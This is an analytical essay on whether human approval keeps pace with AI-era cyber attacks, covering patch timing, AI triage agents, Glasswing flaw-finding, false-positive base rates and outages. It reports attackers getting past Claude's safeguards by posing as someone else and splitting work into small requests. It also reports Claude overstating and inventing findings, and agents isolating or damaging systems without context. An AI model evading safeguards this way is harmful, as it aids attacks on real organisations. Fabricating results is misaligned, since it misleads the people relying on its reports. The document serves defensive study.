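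An automatic rule that isolated the ticketing server at minute 19 would have been too late to stop the agent from taking it over, but would have limited the agent's use of it to minutes instead of more than a day. A night-shift analyst with permission to disconnect the server could have done nearly as well. DIVD's timings are a strong argument against assembling a team before taking the first step, but a weaker one against letting a person take it. A company with a staffed security operations centre would probably have responded much faster than these volunteers did.

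### A newly published flaw

When a software maker publishes a patch, attackers can study it to learn what it fixes, so customers have to install it before somebody exploits the flaw. Google's threat researchers measure time to exploit, the number of days between a patch's release and the first known exploitation of the flaw. Help Net Security reports that the average fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus one in 2024 and an estimated minus seven in 2025. A negative figure means that exploitation began, on average, before a patch was available.

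The mean can be minus seven days even if attackers exploited most flaws after the patch. Suppose they exploit three flaws four days after the patches appear and a fourth 40 days before its patch. The mean is minus seven days, yet a customer who installs every patch within three days avoids three of the four attacks. CrowdStrike reported that attackers exploited 42% of vulnerabilities before public disclosure in 2025. That percentage must refer only to vulnerabilities that somebody exploited, because most are never used in an attack. Rapid7 (2026) found confirmed exploitation of only 146 newly disclosed flaws rated serious or critical in 2025, and put exploited flaws at 0.8% of the volume disclosed.

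When attackers exploit a flaw before its patch exists, neither a person nor a machine can decide to patch in time. Defenders can only limit what outsiders can reach or catch the intruder afterwards. Patching still helps once the patch is out. Help Net Security describes a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software that at least two groups exploited before Microsoft fixed it and three more exploited afterwards. Customers who patched on the first day were safe from new attacks through that flaw by the three later groups.

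Rapid7 instead measures the time from a flaw's publication to its appearance on CISA's list of exploited flaws. The median fell from 8.5 days to 5 days in a year. The mean was higher, at 28.5 days, because a few flaws reached the list long after publication. The fastest attackers need much less time. CrowdStrike (2026) reported in August that groups linked to China had exploited critical flaws within 24 hours of somebody publishing a working demonstration.

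Defenders are much slower. *Detecting and containing AI-powered threats with Google Security Operations agents* (Ramsey and Chakravarty, 2026) cites figures from Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, which covered more than 13,000 organisations. The median time from detecting a flaw to fully patching it was 43 days, and organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list. Ramsey and Chakravarty work for Google and are promoting its automated defences, and the two medians come from different data, but the gap between five days and 43 is too large to be explained by the choice of figures.

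Most of the 43 days is probably spent finding every affected machine, testing the patch and waiting for a night when the business can tolerate an outage. One person can read a vendor's warning and approve a patch in an hour. Software that approved patches instantly would save little time if the company still installed them once a month. Britain's NCSC now recommends patching systems exposed to the internet within hours, which leaves time for one person to approve a patch but hardly for a committee that meets weekly.

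Attackers used the Zammad flaw against DIVD on September 21, nine days before it was published. Intruder's *CVE-2026-102489* (2026) records that CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited flaws on October 2 and set a deadline of October 5 to address it. Three days was a demanding deadline, but it still fell two weeks after the attack on DIVD. Organisations that had already moved to version 7 of Zammad were safe from the start, because attackers could not exploit the flaw there. That routine upgrade, which they could have considered months earlier without time pressure, protected them better than any emergency decision could have.

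Defenders can also gain time by making a flaw harder to reach. In October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) recounts that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. By October 26, according to SC Media UK, attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoys, but nobody had reported mass exploitation. The restrictions may have helped, or attackers may have been slower than people feared. Either way, organisations made a disruptive decision quickly enough to give themselves longer to patch.

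### A spy who stays for months

Espionage intrusions often go undetected for months. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives a median dwell time (the number of days an intruder is present before detection) of 14 days across its 2025 investigations, up from 11 the year before. For espionage, the median was 122 days. Intrusions involving BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that spies install on network equipment, lasted an average of 393 days. These figures cover only detected intrusions that Mandiant investigated, so the stealthiest may be missing.

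If it takes 122 days to notice a spy, a week of deliberation adds about 6% to the spy's stay. An instant automatic decision would save only that week. The harm may well have happened before anyone had a decision to make, so the time condition fails here too, in this case because detection is slow. Many organisations keep their logs for only 90 days, so when they discover a typical espionage case they may be unable to tell how the intruder got in. Keeping logs for longer, and using software to search them, would do more good than removing the need for a person's approval.

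Acting quickly can even do harm at this stage. CISA's warning about uncoordinated isolation applies especially to a spy who has had months to prepare other ways in, because cutting off one machine prompts the spy to use another. Responders do better to find as many of those entry points as they can and close them together, which takes days of investigation.

AI might remove this advantage by making espionage faster. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model against about 30 organisations, with AI doing 80–90% of the work. Forrester's *Anthropic Catches Attackers Using Agents In The Act* explains that the attackers misrepresented who they were and split the operation into small tasks, so that each request looked less suspicious than the whole. Forrester objected to calling the campaign autonomous, because people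 still gave direction at critical points. People also had to check the results, because Claude overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting stolen credentials that didn't work.

Forrester's objection matters for speed as well as for terminology. If the percentage refers to working time, and AI did 90% of the work instantly, the remaining tenth would still take as long as before, so the campaign could run at most ten times faster than a human one. At 80%, the limit would be five times. Attackers who stop to check a model's output are slowed in the same way as defenders who stop to approve a model's actions.

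That limit was already weakening by the summer of 2026. In the Argentine campaign, one Claude agent chose the next task and a second carried it out, so software was making some of the decisions that people had made in 2025. CrowdStrike saw this because the attackers left their tools in a publicly accessible folder, and more careful groups may work differently.

### How fast are attackers improving?

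The newest official test suggests that AI models need less human direction to carry out attacks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that Britain's AI Security Institute built in consultation with the NCSC. A model first completed one of the institute's simulations in April 2026, but that network was small and weakly defended. Zero Energy had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models still broke into it without human help in every run they completed. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never broke in.

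KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its runs. The fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes, and the median cost was $168. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, and a configuration error gave them more internal access at the start than intended. Nobody was defending the network, so the test can't show whether a security team would have noticed or stopped the models.

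Five hours would be plenty of time for a person to decide, if somebody noticed the attack early. The low cost is more worrying, because at $168 per attack, an attacker could afford to try hundreds of organisations or send many agents into one. An analyst who could handle one intrusion would then have a queue of them.

The NCSC responded to the results in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, published on the same day in December. According to KBY Technologies, the agency thinks it possible, "perhaps likely", that the latest models could break into some British organisations' networks, especially those that don't meet its basic standards. It expects freely downloadable models to reach a similar level during 2027. It also cautions that the test doesn't prove AI can reliably break into well-defended organisations, and thinks such attacks would probably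 be detectable. That last judgement matters most for human control, because early detection gives people more time to decide.

Official warnings had been growing more urgent since June, when the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, said that AI would transform cyber attack and defence and that "the timeline is not years, it is months". For a while the attacks did not follow. Martin reported in September that nobody had seen a rise in attacks comparable to the surge in patches, and *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported much the same about exploitation in early November.

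Three weeks later, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that the NCSC had seen a marked rise in these attacks since September, but gave no number. The attacks were easy to detect, though the agency warned that future tools might be stealthier. Rapid7 found that people still drive most of the attacks it tracks and that attackers have been slower to adopt AI agents than the technology allows. The September report's account of AI-assisted attacks is therefore out of date, but the report is still a useful caution against assuming that attackers will immediately do whatever a model can do in a test.

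### Which decisions can wait for a person?

When an intruder is already moving quickly, people are too slow to approve the first containment step, such as isolating one computer or freezing one account. A well-staffed security centre might keep up with the average criminal group of 2025, but it would be too slow for the fastest groups or for an AI agent that tries something new every half-minute. An organisation with nobody on duty at night would be too slow for nearly all attackers.

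A person can often make the larger containment decisions, because a successful first step delays the harm. If software isolates the first infected machine in time, a manager may have an hour to consider whether to disconnect the whole hospital. But if the intruder already controls twenty machines, isolating one delays the harm very little, and the larger decision becomes urgent. None of these measurements shows how often intruders get that far, so they can't justify leaving every decision about a whole network to either people or software.

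A person can also decide in time whether to install most patches or restrict access to an exposed service, as long as the organisation lets one person decide and can carry out the decision the same day. Recovery is usually less urgent once responders have contained the attack, and restoring a compromised backup in haste could let the attacker back in. The case for human judgement is clearest when evicting a spy, because after four months of undetected access, spending another two days looking for hidden ways in will usually do less harm than missing one.

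## How much defensive work do AI systems already do?

AI systems already sort and investigate large numbers of alerts, and they find software flaws faster than people can check them. They do much less containment and repair, because those tasks change live systems or products that other people depend on, and a person usually still approves the change. The published figures cover speed and volume much better than errors, and most come from companies that sell the systems.

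### Triage and investigation at Anthropic

One of the fullest public descriptions of such a system comes from Anthropic (2026), whose own security team uses its Claude models to handle alerts. The team, led by Jackie Bow, named the system CLUE, for "Claude Looks Up Evidence", and had a first version running in a day. If CLUE received the alert about the renamed files, it would work roughly like this:

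1. **Enrichment.** Claude collects context from the company's chat messages, internal documents, code and data stores. It might find a message in which an engineer mentions starting the migration a day early.
2. **Verdict.** Claude labels the alert as a false positive, a true positive, malicious or expected behaviour. An approved migration would presumably count as expected behaviour.
3. **Confidence score.** Claude attaches a score to each alert, which analysts use to decide where to look first.
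4. **Parallel queries.** An analyst who wants to know more asks in ordinary language. One agent splits the question among several others, which search the logs at the same time, and then combines their findings into a summary. This takes three or four minutes.

Bow's team limits which tools and data Claude can use but lets Claude choose the order of the steps, so CLUE is an agent rather than a playbook. It may investigate the same alert differently on different days. The team considers this an advantage because a second investigation sometimes finds something the first one missed. It also makes CLUE harder to test, because a correct verdict one day doesn't guarantee the same verdict the next. Analysts can at least read a transcript of every investigation.

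In 30 days, CLUE ran about 12,000 queries and made 27,000 tool calls, which Anthropic estimates would have taken people 1,870 hours. An average session involves 25 tool calls and nearly 11 queries, so the totals imply about 1,100 investigations, or 36 a day. At about 1.7 hours each, these would have occupied about eleven full-time analysts. The estimate may be too high, because it seems to be based on people running all the same searches, and an analyst might have stopped after five.

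Anthropic also reports that false positives fell from about one alert in three to 7%. One in three was already low for the industry, where published estimates run to 80% and higher. The new rate also doesn't count real attacks that the software dismisses, which are the most dangerous errors. Suppose that out of 300 alerts, 200 deserve attention and 100 are false. If the software removes 85 of the false alerts and nothing else, analysts receive 215 alerts, 7% of them false. If it removes 86 false alerts and 20 that deserved attention, analysts receive 194, and the rate is still 7%.

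Anthropic says accuracy is harder to measure than speed. The team reviews CLUE's verdicts and records disagreements, but it is still working out how often Claude catches things analysts would have missed and how often it misses things they would have caught.

A missed attack matters less if nobody used to read that kind of alert. CLUE now examines thousands of weak signals that nobody previously had time to read, so the company is better off even if CLUE misses a tenth of the attacks among them. The same error rate on alerts that analysts used to read carefully could leave the company worse off.

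CLUE's investigations produce summaries and recommendations, so people still decide how to respond to an attack. But when CLUE labels an alert a false positive, that verdict stands unless somebody checks it, and how well people check is a separate problem.

### Five million alerts at Google

Google sells other organisations an agent that triages and investigates security alerts. In June 2026, Ramsey and Chakravarty reported that it had investigated more than 5 million alerts and cut a typical 30-minute analysis to 60 seconds. Taken literally, these figures imply a saving of about 2.4 million hours. But security teams ignore many of their alerts, so many of these investigations would probably not have happened without the agent.

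The agent gives a verdict with an explanation and can help to close alerts. For containment, Google was offering customers a preview of a mixed design in which AI agents gather evidence and analyse an attack, while fixed playbooks govern the response. Analysts keep control of high-impact actions. If an agent concluded that the file server had ransomware, for example, the playbook would require an analyst's approval to isolate it. A mistaken agent can therefore trigger only prewritten responses, although it could still trigger the wrong one.

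TechInformed notes that Google's announcement left out the agent's false-positive rate, how its performance varies between customers, and detailed criteria for when containment needs human approval. If the agent misjudged only 1% of 5 million alerts, it would have given 50,000 wrong verdicts. Ramsey and Chakravarty also promise a 70% reduction in "both breach risks and costs", without explaining how they arrived at that figure.

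They give more detail about a test of Google's own detection rules. A different agent simulated an attack that had spread through Axios, a widely used software package, and tested the rules on the resulting artificial logs. The rules caught the middle of the attack but missed the initial entry and the final connection to the attackers' servers. Engineers then used the agent's results to write new rules. An agent doing this kind of work can be very useful without being able to block or isolate anything.

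Agents seem to do worse when they have no alert to start from. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 274 papers, including a 2026 benchmark that tested whether leading models could find malicious events in raw Windows logs without hints. The models failed badly. Without an alert, an agent hunting for unnoticed intruders doesn't know which machine or hour to examine. The survey also includes a study of working security operations centres, where language models mostly assisted analysts and seldom made decisions themselves.

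### Containment by agents

Security software has used fixed rules to isolate computers for years. Agents that choose for themselves how to contain an attack are mostly still being researched. One of the larger efforts was Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence, a programme funded by the British defence ministry's laboratory, Dstl, from March 2022 to March 2025. Frazer-Nash, the engineering company that led the research, describes the results in *Realising the potential of autonomous cyber defence* (2025).

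The programme used reinforcement learning to train agents to respond to and recover from attacks that other software had detected. The reward could be for keeping systems available or completing a military mission, and the choice has a large effect on what an agent does. An agent that earned points only for stopping encryption might isolate every server it could reach. If it also lost points for interrupting work, it would have a reason to freeze a single account instead.

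The researchers demonstrated autonomous defence on a "representative" military industrial control system, the kind of equipment that runs physical machinery. Frazer-Nash calls this a world first. They also built prototypes with different degrees of autonomy and had military users evaluate them to learn which ones people would trust. Frazer-Nash says the work gave evidence that autonomous responses on real networks are feasible and identified the main obstacles to using them. But it gives no figures for how often the agents stopped an attack or disrupted legitimate work, so its account provides little evidence of how well they would perform in service.

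Research on language-model agents has also focused more on detecting attacks and repairing flaws than on response. Shahriar and colleagues counted 27 papers on detection, 19 on repair and only six on response. They explain that fully autonomous response is uncommon because quarantining a machine or cutting a network connection can seriously disrupt operations.

Two experiments in the survey address parts of this difficulty. In one, teams of agents played through imagined incidents in tabletop exercises. Partly centralised teams covered multi-stage attacks better, as did teams whose agents argued with one another. In the other, an agent tested security changes on an isolated copy of a cloud system and applied only the verified steps to the real one. Such testing could catch many harmful changes before they reach customers, but it takes time, which is scarce when an intruder is already active.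 The copy may also lack an old program that nobody remembered was connected to the server.

### Who keeps a human checkpoint?

The survey also compares how much independence researchers give attacking and defending agents. Shahriar and colleagues sorted 47 offensive and 35 defensive systems into four levels by how much authority each was designed to have.

| What the system may do | Offensive systems | Defensive systems |
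|---|---|---|
| Only recommend actions | 0 | 5 |
| Assist a human operator | 3 | 15 |
| Carry out parts of a task, with approval at critical points | 5 | 10 |
| Work from start to finish with little or no human involvement | 39 | 5 |

By the paper's count, 85.7% of the defensive systems keep some form of human approval, compared with 17.0% of the offensive ones. This count assumes that every system below the top level has an approval step, including five defensive systems that only make recommendations and so have no actions to approve. Excluding those five lowers the defensive share only to 83%, so the contrast doesn't depend on the assumption.

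A more serious limit is that these systems come from research papers and may differ from the ones companies have installed. Many of the offensive agents also worked in sandboxes, where a mistake does little harm.

Shahriar and colleagues attribute the difference to deliberate caution rather than weaker ability. That is plausible, and it fits Chismon's objection that mistakes hurt defenders more than attackers. But the counts can't show which explanation is right, because developers who doubted an agent's ability would also add an approval step. The difference matters to defenders whatever its cause, because if attackers adopt the more autonomous designs while defenders wait for approvals, the attackers will gain time at every approval step.

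A system advertised as needing no human input may still have a human checkpoint, as XBOW did when a security team reviewed its 1,060 findings. Mayoral-Vilches reports that before this review, automated "validators" tested each suspected flaw, for example by opening a web page to see whether a planted script ran. Sometimes a second language model also reviewed the first one's result.

Mayoral-Vilches takes the human review that followed as evidence that the system needed people to filter out its mistakes. The company said it needed the review to comply with a policy on automated tools set by HackerOne, which runs the leaderboard. If so, the review itself doesn't show how much the system depended on people, but the number of findings the reviewers rejected would. If they rejected 300 of the 1,060, the slogan exaggerated the system's ability, but if they rejected three, it exaggerated only how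 automated the process was.

### Finding flaws

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, the contest that Adkins and colleagues cite, tested whether AI systems could fix software flaws as well as find them. For the final in August 2025, the organisers planted 70 flaws in widely used open-source programs. The teams' systems found 54 of them and produced working patches for 43. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted.

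Models have improved much since then. On CyberGym, an academic test of how well models find vulnerabilities, the best scores rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 companies and other organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for general release.

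Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that Anthropic and its partners had already found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the web's traffic, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

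Anthropic also scanned open-source software itself. This part of the project is the best documented, because Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals on a dashboard. They stood as follows on November 2:

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates that Claude found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
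| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The stages aren't strictly sequential, because 3,225 of the reports went to maintainers without an outside firm's check. Even so, the totals show that people have fallen far behind. The firms have reviewed about one candidate in six, and Anthropic says human review is the step that limits how many flaws it can disclose. It also hasn't yet had the capacity to report many confirmed flaws.

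The firms confirmed 94.2% of the candidates they reviewed. That rate may not hold for the rest, because the reviewed candidates aren't a random sample. Anthropic gives priority to the flaws that look most serious. The confirmed total also includes previously reported flaws and flaws that a maintainer is unlikely to fix, for instance because attackers can't normally reach the code.

Patrick Garrity's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026) uses Anthropic's own records to question the results. It counts 1,670 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings in Anthropic's public ledger of individual flaws. It also traces 442 officially catalogued vulnerabilities to Anthropic and finds that attackers had exploited only two. VulnCheck sells information about vulnerabilities, so it has an interest in showing that long lists of flaws need expert sorting.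 The low exploitation count is also weak evidence that the flaws were harmless, because attackers exploit few vulnerabilities of any origin and the project aims to find flaws before attackers do.

Claude is less reliable at judging the severity of bugs than at finding them. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) found that Claude rated 91.5% of flaws high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3% of the same flaws. In Anthropic's own May figures, reviewers confirmed that 62.4% of the 1,752 open-source flaws Claude had rated high or critical were that severe. These errors waste the time of the people fixing the flaws, because they use severity to decide what to fix first.

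OpenAI has a comparable programme. SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI's tool, Codex Security, examined 1.2 million commits (recorded changes to code) in 30 days and identified nearly 800 critical flaws and more than 10,000 high-severity ones. These counts don't show how many of the flaws were fixed.

### Fixing them

By Anthropic's count, maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 reported flaws by November, which is 12% of those reported and 1.7% of all the candidates. In May they had patched 75 of 530 serious flaws, or 14%, and Anthropic expected many more patches soon because most of the reports were recent. The number of patches grew, but reports grew about as fast. Maintainers have had little time to act on many of the newer reports, so 12% probably understates the share of these flaws they will eventually fix.

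It isn't clear how many patches there are, because the dashboard and Anthropic's ledger disagree. VulnCheck found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in the ledger. In September, the dashboard had shown 421 patches and the ledger 202. Over the next two months, maintainers fixed 208 more flaws according to the dashboard, but only 15 more according to the ledger. The dashboard may include fixes that Anthropic hasn't yet entered in the ledger, which it updates in occasional large batches.

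Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complained in June that there was "something fishy about the data" and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. Anthropic has a good reason to keep unpatched flaws secret, because publishing them would help attackers, but that doesn't justify leaving disagreements between its own totals unexplained.

The contest systems in 2025 patched 80% of the planted flaws they found. Much of the difference from Glasswing's 12% comes from what counts as a fix. A contest patch had to pass the organisers' tests, whereas an open-source maintainer, often a volunteer, has to understand the report, agree that the flaw matters, check that the patch breaks nothing and release a new version. Anthropic reported in May that serious flaws took two weeks on average to patch, and that some maintainers had asked it to slow down.

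Companies that repair their own code move faster than open-source maintainers. Customers of Claude Security, a tool for scanning private code, used it to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in its first three weeks, more than open-source maintainers fixed in nearly seven months of Glasswing. Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta* explains that the tool gives instructions for a specific patch, which users can then work through with Claude. CyberScoop notes that approval stays with the user. These customers could patch faster, even with human approval, because the people checking the patches worked for the company that wanted them.

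Writing a good patch can also be hard for AI. Shahriar and colleagues describe a 2025 benchmark on which even the best repair agents seldom wrote a patch that both stopped the attack and left the program working. Today's models are much stronger, but a patch still has to do both. In June 2026 OpenAI was still evaluating its model's performance on complex code and real repair work, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI wants AI to fix vulnerabilities, not just find them*.

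OpenAI and Google DeepMind have both responded to the backlog by helping to patch vulnerabilities. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) announced a programme with the security firm Trail of Bits, in which engineers review the AI's findings and help to patch them, so that maintainers have less to do. OpenAI reports that more than 30 projects agreed to take part, including the programming languages Python and Go. Google DeepMind's CodeMender is an agent that writes security patches. When Google announced it in October 2025, it had contributed 72 fixes to open-source projects, and researchers were reviewing every patch before submitting it.

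Anthropic has added an option with less human review. Since October, its *OSS Scanner* (2026) has offered projects that sign up reports straight from Anthropic's models, as soon as a scan finishes. Anthropic intends the service for projects that already keep up with their serious flaws. Maintainers check the reports themselves, which removes the delay at Anthropic's end.

The first published results suggest that the scanner's reports may need a lot of checking. According to VulnCheck, the maintainers of curl, a program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices, had published 34 of these reports. They had decided that 19 weren't vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities and not yet assessed nine. They therefore confirmed about a quarter of the reports they had assessed, far below the 94.2% that the outside firms confirmed. One project isn't enough to establish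 the scanner's accuracy, and curl is a hard case because experts have searched its code for years. Some of the rejected reports may describe real bugs that an attacker couldn't use, but a maintainer still has to read each report to find that out.

AI could help read reports, and a project might reasonably let an agent discard obvious duplicates or test whether a reported flaw can be reproduced. Releasing the patch is a weightier decision, because any mistakes in it reach everyone who installs the new version. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched when the maintainers release a fix, but organisations typically take weeks to apply one, so some of the 629 patched flaws are probably still open on many of the machines that run the software.

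## What goes wrong when defensive systems act on their own?

Even a very accurate detector can be wrong most of the times it acts, because attacks are rare. Suppose a company's network carries 100,000 sessions (single connections by a user or program) a day, 10 of them malicious. The detector catches 99% of the malicious sessions and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the harmless ones, and software isolates the user behind every flagged session. About 100 of the roughly 110 sessions flagged each day would be harmless.

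The software isolates about 10 attackers (99% of 10) and about 100 innocent users (0.1% of 99,990). The detector has judged 99.9% of all sessions correctly, yet about nine in ten of the isolations are mistakes. In general:

share of isolations that are correct = (r × d) / (r × d + (1 − r) × f)

Here r is the share of sessions that are malicious, d is the share of attacks the detector catches, and f is the share of harmless sessions it wrongly flags. When attacks are rare and the detector catches nearly all of them, the software isolates about f/r innocent users for every attacker. In this example f is ten times r, so it isolates about ten.

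| Detector | Attackers isolated | Innocent users isolated | Isolations that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 99%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 9.9 | 100 | 91% |
| Catches 100%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 10 | 100 | 91% |
| Catches 99%, wrongly flags 0.01% | 9.9 | 10 | 50% |
| Catches 99%, wrongly flags 0.001% | 9.9 | 1 | 9% |
| Same as the first row, with a second check before acting | 9.4 | 5 | 35% |

Catching the last 1% of attacks makes almost no difference to the share of mistakes, while cutting false alarms tenfold reduces it a lot. In the last row, an AI agent investigates each alert before the system acts. It dismisses 95% of the false alarms but also 5% of the real attacks, which lets one more attacker through every two days. A second check works this well only if it uses different evidence from the detector. If the detector flags people for working at odd hours and the agent also treats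 odd hours as suspicious, the agent will confirm many of the detector's mistakes.

People commit the base-rate fallacy when they judge an alarm by the accuracy of the test and forget how rare the event it detects is. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this to computer security by imagining a small installation with 100,000 events and two intrusions a day. With a false alarm rate of 0.1%, only about 2% of alarms would be real, even if the detector caught every intrusion. For two-thirds of them to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to 0.001%. Some detectors that researchers had tested by then came close to that rate, but several produced between ten and a thousand times too many false alarms.

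Axelsson assumed his numbers of events and intrusions, and detectors have improved since 2000. But the formula applies to an AI model as it did to older software, and in at least one category most alerts are still false alarms. According to The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026), 94.1% of AI-related alerts in security operations centres were noise and 5.8% were genuine risks.

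Axelsson worried that a security officer who received so many false alarms would soon ignore all alarms. Software would keep acting on every one, and 100 people a day would lose their connection. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the dilemma that acting on every signal is costly, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. It proposes policies based on waiting before responding. Waiting can bring more evidence, but by then it may be too late to stop a fast intruder.

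### A faulty update on eight million computers

The calculation above assumes that the defensive software works properly. On July 19, 2024, a widely used defensive product crashed the computers it was supposed to protect.

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor is a program that watches a computer for signs of attack and blocks malicious activity. On Windows, part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can start before malware does and see what other programs do. An error in an ordinary program usually stops only that program, but an error in the kernel can crash the whole computer.

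CrowdStrike updates the sensor in two ways. New versions of the program go through lengthy testing, including Microsoft's certification. Between versions, the company sends out small files of detection rules so that customers have protection against new techniques quickly. One of these files caused the outage. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure back five months:

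1. In February 2024 a new version of the sensor introduced a type of rule for detecting attacks that abuse named pipes, a Windows channel through which programs exchange data. The definition of this type listed 21 pieces of information for a rule to check, but the sensor's code supplied only 20.
2. The mismatch went unnoticed because the rules used in testing, and the first ones sent to customers, had a wildcard in the 21st position. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never had to look up the missing value.
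3. On July 19 CrowdStrike released two more rules, and one of them did check the 21st value. The program that validates new rules let them through because it also assumed that the sensor would supply 21 values.
4. Sensors that received the file tried to read the missing value, went past the end of the list into other memory, and crashed Windows.

The file CrowdStrike released at 04:09 UTC on July 19 was a routine update to gather data on possible new attack techniques, according to the company's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). More than 8 million Windows systems went into reboot loops, as TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports. The sensor starts early in the boot process, so a computer that restarted could crash again before anyone could use it. Cybersecurity Help's *CrowdStrike publishes final root cause analysis of Falcon Sensor outages*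 lists airlines, banks and healthcare services among those affected. About 99% of the sensors were back online by July 29.

No AI system made a decision in this sequence. CrowdStrike's engineers write the matching criteria in such rules, and the company says these rules are separate from the sensor's AI detection. CrowdStrike sells that AI, so it had a reason to stress the separation, but the crash data it published also fit an ordinary programming error. The sensor also didn't mistake harmless activity for an attack, and a detector with no false positives could have crashed in the same way.

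The outage is therefore relevant to AI defence mainly because defensive products need deep access and speed. CrowdStrike's sensor had deep access to each computer so that it could stop malware, and the company could change the sensor's rules quickly because attackers change their techniques quickly. CrowdStrike had not released the file in stages, as it now does, so the fault reached customers around the world before anyone could learn from the first crashes. An AI agent that contained attacks across many companies would need similar access and might act even faster.

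### Missing context

A defensive system can also work exactly as designed and still do harm because it lacks a fact that somebody in the company knows. Kang, Yun and Choi (2026), in *SecODD*, analyse a scenario much like the approved migration that looks like ransomware. The agent cuts off the server, ends users' sessions and freezes the account the service runs under, so customers lose the service.

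The agent in this scenario observes the renaming correctly but lacks the record of approved changes, so a more sensitive sensor wouldn't help. Kang and colleagues constructed the scenario to test their proposed rules for such agents. Publicly documented cases of planned work being mistaken for an attack are hard to find.

Patching provides better evidence of harm from missing context. In November 2026 a series of outages hit the United States. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) lists a nationwide halt to flights, days of trouble with Microsoft's email and messaging, and failures at Apple, United Airlines, several banks and the National Security Agency (NSA). Markwayne Mullin, the secretary of homeland security, said he was 98% certain that the outages were not a cyberattack. He blamed new technology running on top of very old computer systems.

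At least some of the disruption seems to have come from hurried patches for flaws that AI had found. Betz (2026) reports in *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages* that the bank's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, attributed recent banking outages to real-time AI cybersecurity patching. Forlini (2026) reports in *'A failure of implementation'* that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner also linked the banking outages, and the NSA's, to badly implemented patches.

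The patching explanation is less certain for the other outages. The Washington Sun reported that bank chiefs and the NSA had told Congress that AI-driven patches were to blame. Crosscheck's *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress* (2026) rated that claim misleading because it rested on three anonymous sources and conflicted with official explanations from the aviation regulator, JPMorgan and the NSA. Six days later, Betz reported Moynihan's statement, which supports the patching explanation for Bank of America but doesn't settle what happened elsewhere.

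Joe Levy, who runs the security company Sophos, also thinks that preventive work caused much, but not all, of the disruption. Alspach (2026), in *Sophos CEO On Why The Push To Prevent AI Attacks*, quotes him as saying that organisations were patching and reconfiguring their systems to prepare for stronger AI attacks. Levy based his view on what the affected organisations had disclosed, and his company sells services to organisations preparing in this way.

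Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to join 3,000 of its own staff in patching flaws exposed by Anthropic's Mythos model, so people still did much of the fixing. Amit Shah, who runs the software company InstaLILY AI, told Forlini that the AI may not know what else will break when someone fixes a flaw, while the person approving the patch sees a recommendation and not the systems it touches. If he is right, requiring a person's approval adds little when neither the person nor the AI knows what the patch could break. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance said that staff don't always have time to test every update fully.

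### Has an AI defender caused an outage?

There are few, if any, publicly documented cases of an AI agent choosing a defensive action and taking a system down by itself. The November outages are the closest to a major case from 2026, but they don't show an agent doing this.

The lack of reported accidents doesn't show that AI defenders are safe. Kang and colleagues note that fully unattended cyber defence isn't yet ordinary practice, so there have been few opportunities for such accidents. A company whose agent disconnected the wrong server for ten minutes would also have little reason to announce it, and might record it as a network fault.

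AI agents have certainly caused damage. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases with no attacker involved. Cyera sells a product for guarding AI agents, and its count isn't limited to agents used for defence. Calculating a failure rate would also require knowing how many agents were running and for how long.

Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, expects strange failures once AI agents look after live systems. He is responding to a proposal by Boris Tane, who founded a company that builds such agents. Tane wants the agents to respond first when software breaks and to call a person only if they get stuck. Hochstein compares this to automating a control system, because the agents would act to keep the system healthy. He thinks AI agents may be the most complex software people have ever built, so putting them in control adds a complicated part that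 can itself go wrong. This is a forecast about agents that keep software running, but it applies equally to defensive agents that isolate servers.

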